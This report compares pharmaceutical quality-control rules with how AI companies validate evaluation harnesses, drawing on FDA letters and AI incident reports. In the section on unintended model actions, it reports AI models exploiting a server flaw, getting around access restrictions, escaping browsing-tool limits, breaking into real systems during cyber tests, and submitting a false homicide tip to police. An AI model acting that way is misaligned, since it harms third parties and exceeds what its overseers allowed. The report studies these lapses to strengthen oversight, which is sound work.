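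FDA investigators visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, reports insects and filth in the building. It also says that the company released finished drugs without testing them for microbes and accepted ingredients based on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the certificates were reliable. The quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before the drugs left the factory.

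The firm had also used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA objected that nobody had reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, though it did not object to the use of AI in itself. It cited § 211.22(c), which requires the quality unit to approve or reject specifications. That paragraph doesn't mention AI, but an unreviewed specification violates it regardless of who or what drafted the text.

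The investigators also found that Purolea had never validated its manufacturing process before selling its products. According to the letter, the firm said it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent never told it that validation was required. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorized human in the quality unit must review and clear the AI's output.

According to the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist, this warning letter is probably the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer's view that the letter doesn't mean the agency is against AI. That seems right, since a firm with leaves on the floor and no microbial testing would have received a warning letter even if it hadn't used AI.

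The missing validation is the more useful part of the case. A reviewer who corrected every error in the AI-written documents would still have missed it, because there was no validation document to correct. Finding such a gap takes someone who knows what should be there. A laboratory has the same problem when a model writes both its scorer and the scorer's test cases. A reviewer can confirm that all 50 cases pass without noticing that none of them contains a refusal.

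### Able Laboratories and the unit that read the printouts

A quality unit that does review records can fail too. In 2005 Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled its entire product line and went bankrupt. FDA inspectors found that laboratory staff had been changing failing results to passing ones in the software that ran their chromatography instruments, which measure how much of each substance a sample contains. Able's quality unit had approved the batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trails, which still contained the original failing results.

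The quality unit is in a similar position to the manager in an earlier section who signs off on a score of 41%. Whoever prepares the summary decides what the checker sees, so an independent checker who receives only the final table adds little beyond a signature.

### The same jobs in an AI company

The invented company could divide the work on its dangerous-capability test as follows.

| Job | Counterpart in drug rules | Who does it |
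|---|---|---|
| Write the tasks, scorer and test plan | Production or study staff | The evaluation team |
| Approve the plan before the run | Quality control unit approves procedures and specifications | A checker who wrote none of it |
| Block a score | Quality control unit rejects a batch | The checker, with no need for the launch manager's agreement |
| Read raw outputs | Quality assurance unit compares the report with the raw data | The checker, who chooses which replies to read |
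| List every run | Master schedule | The checker, from the harness's own logs |

The task in the last row prevents a kind of error that no test of the harness can detect. Suppose a model's true result is just above the 50% threshold, and a single run has a one in four chance of falling below it. If the team runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, it has a 76% chance of reporting a figure below the threshold. Every run was correct and the code worked, so only someone with a list of all five runs can see what happened.

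Blocking a score has to have a consequence, which the company should decide in advance. A batch of tablets that the unit has not approved stays in the warehouse, but a company might release a model without an approved score and leave the score out of the document. One reasonable rule is to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply the extra safeguards until there is a valid result. The launch manager then has no reason to pressure the checker to get a model out, though the temptation to avoid the safeguards remains.

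### What companies describe

OpenAI's safety reviewers have less power to refuse than a drug maker's quality unit, which can itself stop a batch from leaving the warehouse. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

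OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds a fixed review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews are the closest OpenAI comes to approving a batch, and they improve on reviewing a model once, just before launch. However, they still rely on evidence that other people produce. So do safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as a long-term aim. If a safety case cites a score of 47% and the scorer was wrong, its conclusion can be wrong even if the argument is perfectly structured.

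Anthropic came closer to a working quality unit in its training than in its evaluations. Models train in reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks that have much in common with benchmarks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. In April the company froze changes for about a month. The environments' owners tested and repaired their work while separate teams rebuilt the system, and no repaired environment could return to training without being recertified. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during the freeze.

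This arrangement separated building from checking and gave people the power to block work. It sometimes failed because human reviewers dismissed valid warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. It also did not cover evaluations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### The police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

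Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that this arrangement let through. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

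The sensitive form was a police tip line. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and one task concerned an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to remember someone matching the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. The police system treated the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

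| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its own test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of notification. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

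A separate checker's best chance to stop it was before the run. The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A reviewer with no knowledge of language models could have asked what a visitor to a random webpage can change, and forms would have come to mind fairly soon. But the list looks careful, and a reviewer with ten other plans to approve might well have signed it.

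After the run, a checker could only have shortened the delay. The false statement was in the log for anyone who opened it, but finding it by chance was unlikely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes an earlier search of its cybersecurity tests, gives a sense of the odds. It reports six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model broke into real organizations' systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening at least one of the six, and would have had to read roughly 55,000 for a 95% chance. Random sampling works well for estimating how often a scorer misreads replies, but it works badly for finding rare, serious events. To find those, the checker needs a rule that picks out runs, such as every run in which the model sent data to an outside site.

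Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review that METR was preparing. A master schedule listing each evaluation and whether it had a network connection would have made that set hard to overlook. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reading the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

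Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The scan may not have included the tip's transcript, or the tip may have been less severe than what the scan was looking for. Either way, a clean result applies only to what the search was designed to find.

The July break-ins would have been easier to prevent. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the test environment, left the connection open. The earliest incident in that first group dates from April, and neither company noticed until July. A checker would have needed neither expertise nor luck to discover that the installation did not match the plan, only to try reaching an outside address from inside the environment before the first run.

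Drug rules directly address this kind of gap between two firms. The FDA reminded Purolea's owner that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and § 211.22 requires the manufacturer's own quality unit to approve or reject what a contractor makes. Anthropic reached a similar position on its own and approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network settings before every evaluation, state the permitted targets in the prompt, confirm that each challenge is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. These are good controls, but none requires someone other than the person who chose the settings to verify them.

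### Scarce reviewers, delay and independence in name only

Few people understand both cyberattacks and scoring code, and those who check tests are not building them. Anthropic's experience in the spring supports the objection, since warnings piled up faster than people could deal with them. But much of the work in the table above needs care more than rare skill. A methodical person with access to the logs can list the runs, test the network connection and recount the marks. Reading the replies does take an expert, but § 58.35 requires independence only study by study, so two evaluation teams can check each other's work. This will be harder for an organization whose five evaluators all use one harness, since they probably share its blind spots.

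Delay is a fair objection to advance review, but skipping review doesn't rule out delay. The pauses of 2026 mostly followed failures. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of the break-ins, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Nobody knows how many such pauses advance review would have prevented, so these cases don't prove that it saves time overall.

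The hardest objection to answer is that the unit may be independent in name only. A quality unit's staff work for the company they check, in drug firms as in AI companies, and Able's unit approved its batches for years. But drug makers also face inspectors who can visit, ask for the unit's records and publish a letter like Purolea's. An AI company's internal checker has no comparable inspectors behind it. The company could make the checker's independence easier to test by disclosing how many plans and scores the checker refused in a year. A count of zero would need some explanation. The company could also add a few deliberately wrong scores to the checker's queue, as the earlier section suggested for the experts who review a model judge.

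### Outside evaluators and published outputs

If a company's own checker lacks independence, outsiders can do part of the work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the right to publish. Outsiders usually lose their independence over these terms, so it's encouraging that they are written down. The three stated subjects don't include checking the software that produces OpenAI's scores, though an assessor who relies on a score would have good reason to ask about it.

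Outside evaluators make the same kinds of mistakes as developers. The UK AI Security Institute is independent of the companies whose models it tests, yet it reported an incident in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the institute's test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time. Its independence did not fix its test plan, which needed a second reader as much as Anthropic's did. An outside evaluator also depends on the company for access. METR's review found the January transcripts because METR was to receive all of them rather than a selection.

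Publishing raw outputs goes further, because anyone can then check them. But volunteers tend to look for the errors that hurt them. Carlini, who found the grading errors in CORE-Bench, worked for the company whose model had scored too low because of them. Publication also has limits when the outputs are sensitive. Anthropic released one lightly redacted transcript from the July incidents and held back others to protect the organizations involved. Its October report, which covers different cases, does not name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

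The company with 300 planted flaws could not publish its replies without giving the answers to whoever trains the next model. It could instead publish the list of runs and the number of right, wrong and unreadable replies, and let an outside evaluator read the replies in confidence. The evaluator, not the company, should choose which replies to read.

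## What current guidance asks of AI evaluation software

A company that wants its harness checked, by its own staff or an outside evaluator, will find little official guidance on how to do it. As of December 2026, none of the main US, EU and international texts on AI evaluation specifically requires a developer to validate its evaluation software. Most of these texts are voluntary and treat the software as one part of a sound evaluation. The closest thing to a validation clause is in a standard for testing laboratories that is not about AI.

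### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

NIST, the US standards agency, released the first public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary. The intended readers are technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the document still appears to be a draft.

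Its nine practices follow the order of an evaluation. Evaluators define an objective and choose benchmarks, then design a protocol, write the code, run it, track the results and debug. Finally, they analyze the results, share the details and report claims with suitable qualifications.

NIST recommends documenting the evaluation protocol, including how many times the model attempts each item and, for agents, the scaffold and the budget of tokens, time and money. It warns that a statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format, which can change results. It also suggests publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

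The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small group that works on AI safety credentials, objects that the draft gives no guidance on when to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. A regulated company would look for that guidance under change control.

The National Fair Housing Alliance tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that human auditors found hallucinations and prompt-template failures in the raw data that automated scoring had missed. The alliance also warned that a provider can break the pipeline by withdrawing a judge model, and it asked for a written plan to replace the judge.

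The same letter called for stricter standards where AI affects housing, credit, jobs or health care, which resembles the FDA's approach of matching effort to risk. The draft mentions that high-stakes assessments may look at worst-case behavior, but that is advice on what to measure, not on how thoroughly to test the code.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of a setting that evaluators weigh against cost. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from TAU-bench, almost every agent scored higher on predicting its own failures. A confident, correct agent looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so grading errors can distort measures other than accuracy.

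NIST has two related drafts. Comments on AI 200-2, a testing framework called TEVV-Athlon, closed on 6 October (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February. An uplift study measures how much a system helps people do a task, which no test of a harness can measure.

### International guidance for outside evaluators

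Government institutes from nine countries and the EU gave more detailed guidance on software in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) builds on NIST's draft, is also voluntary, and is aimed at outside evaluators who run existing tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance document.

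The network recommends established frameworks such as Inspect, because they reduce the risk of errors in custom code and make results easier to reproduce. This is sensible, but Inspect's changelog shows that a framework can misread answers too. The guidance does not ask evaluators to assess the framework as a supplier, but it does advise them to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences, which could catch many of the same faults.

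Its advice on records is close to what a drug laboratory would expect. Evaluators should:

- number each version of an evaluation, so that every result leads back to the version that produced it
- keep the full inputs and outputs of both the tested model and any model judge
- record the model version, the provider, all relevant settings and the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact state of the software
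- label each run as debugging, development or final
- document each change to the protocol, with the reason and the effect on results

The network also advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. This is the clearest request for a scorer test in any of the AI texts. Such a comparison would probably have exposed the extractor that read "I" as an answer, but it is less likely to reveal rare faults, such as giving full marks when the reference answer is empty, which a tester has to trigger with a scripted case.

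Some of the advice is hard to follow on a small test. The network suggests setting aside 20–30% of the items for the final evaluation, to avoid tuning a protocol to the questions that produce the final score. If the invented company with 300 planted security flaws did this, it would have 60 to 90 tasks left for the reported score, and the sampling error would grow from nearly six points either way to between 10 and 13. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. The company could write separate practice tasks and keep all 300 for the final run.

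The guidance does not cover how to build an evaluation, so the company's test falls partly outside it. It also leaves agent evaluations to other texts, although many of its practices apply to those evaluations. The network acknowledges that it has not settled what evaluators with limited resources should do first. Under the FDA's guidance, a device maker would start with the functions whose failure could do the most harm.

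### What the EU Code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more closely tied to the law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the EU's AI Act binds them either way. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk" under Article 55 of the Act. Under the timetable as of July 2025, given in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the Act's obligations began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

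Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity generally means that the result reflects what the test measured and not a flaw in the method. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means that repeating the evaluation gives consistent results.

None of these terms refers specifically to software, but internal validity depends on it. An evaluation whose scorer rejects correct replies has a flawed method, and its developer could hardly claim internal validity. Reproducibility is weaker protection, because anyone who reran the original CORE-Bench scorer on the same answers would have gotten the same errors.

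The Code is more specific about scaffolds. Appendix 3.2, as summarized in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities. These methods must carry a low risk of underestimating the model and match the resources of people who might misuse it. Examples include scaffolding, tools, prompts and computing time. A signatory that reported only a weak scaffold's result, such as Opus 4.5's 42% on CORE-Bench, would struggle to meet this requirement if a better scaffold was available.

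The requirement can also grow over time because it is tied to the "state of the art". *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a copy of the chapter, records the signatories' agreement that they will often need the most advanced methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. If leading evaluators began routinely publishing scorer tests, a signatory that had none would be in a weaker position. That depends on how the AI Office reads the Code, and a company could reasonably argue that "state of the art" applies to evaluation methods, not software quality control.

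Signatories must also have independent evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, for a model shown to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. An independent evaluation provides a useful second measurement when it runs on a different harness, because reusing the developer's harness will probably repeat its mistakes.

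### Accredited laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025

The international standard ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), applies to laboratories that test anything from drinking water to steel. Clause 7.11 covers systems that collect, process, record, report, store or retrieve data, and a harness does most of these things. According to *7.11 Control of Data and Information Management*, an unofficial reproduction of the clause, a laboratory must validate the functionality of such a system, including its interfaces, "before introduction".

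A laboratory must validate the system again after changes, as the software vendor Datamine explains. It may treat commercial off-the-shelf software as already validated if it uses the software within the product's intended scope, but it remains responsible for its own configuration. For a harness, this allowance has the same weakness as the GAMP categories, because the laboratory would have to notice when its test falls outside that scope. It would also have to decide whether free, open-source software counts as commercial.

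In accreditation, an independent body examines whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular kinds of tests, looking at its staff, methods, equipment and records as well as its software. An accredited laboratory still has to validate its systems, and the accreditation body checks that the laboratory has a working procedure for doing so.

This may be the closer model for AI evaluation because a harness produces measurements. A drug factory can validate a system and then use it for years on the same tablets, while an evaluation team may replace its benchmark, scaffold and judge within months. An outside body could not approve every new version in time, but it could check that the team tests each one and investigates odd results.

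The standard also includes routine checks on results. ANSI's *Ensuring the Validity of Results in ISO/IEC 17025:2017* lists reference materials, repeated tests and proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results. If teams using the three programs described earlier had run such a test with LLaMA-65B on MMLU in 2023, the team with the far lower score would have had to explain the difference before publishing.

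Another rule would help a company whose score is close to a threshold. NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), from Australia's accreditation body, explains that a laboratory reporting whether something conforms to a requirement must agree beforehand with the customer on a "decision rule" that settles how to allow for measurement uncertainty, and must include that rule in the report.

The company with 300 tasks could decide to apply its safeguards whenever the upper end of the 95% interval reaches 50%. A score of 47% would then trigger them, because its interval extends to almost 53%. A model would have to solve 133 tasks or fewer, about 44%, to avoid them. Whether that is too cautious is a policy judgment, but the company would have made it before seeing the score.

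Accreditation has limits for AI evaluation because laboratories have no equivalent of the reference materials chemists buy, such as a sample with a certified amount of lead. Nobody can supply a model with a certified ability to find security flaws. Proficiency tests can only partly replace such materials, because laboratories that share a harness can all get the same wrong answer.

The standard also leaves much to interpretation. *Guidelines for the management of digitalised systems in laboratories* (Salingros, 2024) takes 95 pages to guide accredited laboratories on their digital systems. An AI evaluation team would need further guidance on model judges, hosted models and agents.

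### A shared format for results

To compare results, laboratories need to record them in the same way. Every Eval Ever is a common format and public database for AI evaluation results, led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that about 230,000 results have been converted so far, from 31 formats.

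*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a format for recording evaluation results. Each record covers who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and how to interpret the score. It can also include the outputs for individual questions. Tools automatically convert results from HELM, the EleutherAI harness and Inspect into this format.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a related reporting project, lists the harness, or "evaluation library," as a required part of each record in the format, with fields for its name and version. A reader could use the version to tell whether a GPQA score predates the EleutherAI harness's fix to the answer options.

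Many other details are missing because contributors may leave fields blank. IBM Research found that model providers named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time, and gave settings such as temperature, which controls randomness, less than a quarter of the time. Allowing blanks is understandable, since requiring complete records would have kept out much of the existing data, and the format at least shows which details are missing.

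Every record gets a unique identifier, and nobody can delete or silently overwrite it. Conflicting results stay side by side. The database therefore has something like an audit trail, but the trail starts only when someone submits a score. An automatic check examines each submission before publication, though a well-formed record can still contain a score from a faulty scorer.

The organizers also reran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard. Most results matched the official ones, and the team traced the mismatches to procedural faults. Such comparisons are stronger evidence about a harness than the metadata is, and the shared format makes them easier.

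### Five controls compared

The table compares these texts with the pharmaceutical and device rules from earlier sections. "Implied" marks a control that the text does not name but that an evaluator would probably need in order to meet a broader requirement.

| Text and status | Written requirements | Scorer tests | Change control | Raw data kept | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | Objective and protocol settings | Debugging | Tracks results, but sets no triggers for a retest | Encourages sharing item results and transcripts | Not among the nine practices |
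| International network guidance (voluntary) | Objective, definition of what is measured, and protocol | Comparison with human judgments | Version numbers and a reason for each protocol change | Full logs, including the judge's | Written for outside evaluators, but sets no review of their software |
| EU Code, safety chapter (voluntary, linked to binding law) | Implied | Implied by internal validity | Implied by reproducibility | Implied by reproducibility | Outside evaluators, with two exemptions |
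| ISO/IEC 17025 (voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it) | Methods and decision rules | Validation before use, reference materials and proficiency tests | Validation after changes | Controlled records | Outside assessors, if the laboratory seeks accreditation |
| Every Eval Ever (voluntary format) | None | None | Harness version and permanent records | Optional | None |
| Drug and device rules (binding, with non-binding guidance on methods) | Intended use and specifications | Testing in proportion to risk | Assessment and any retest before the change takes effect | Test records and laboratory data | Quality unit for drugs; for device software, a reviewer when appropriate |
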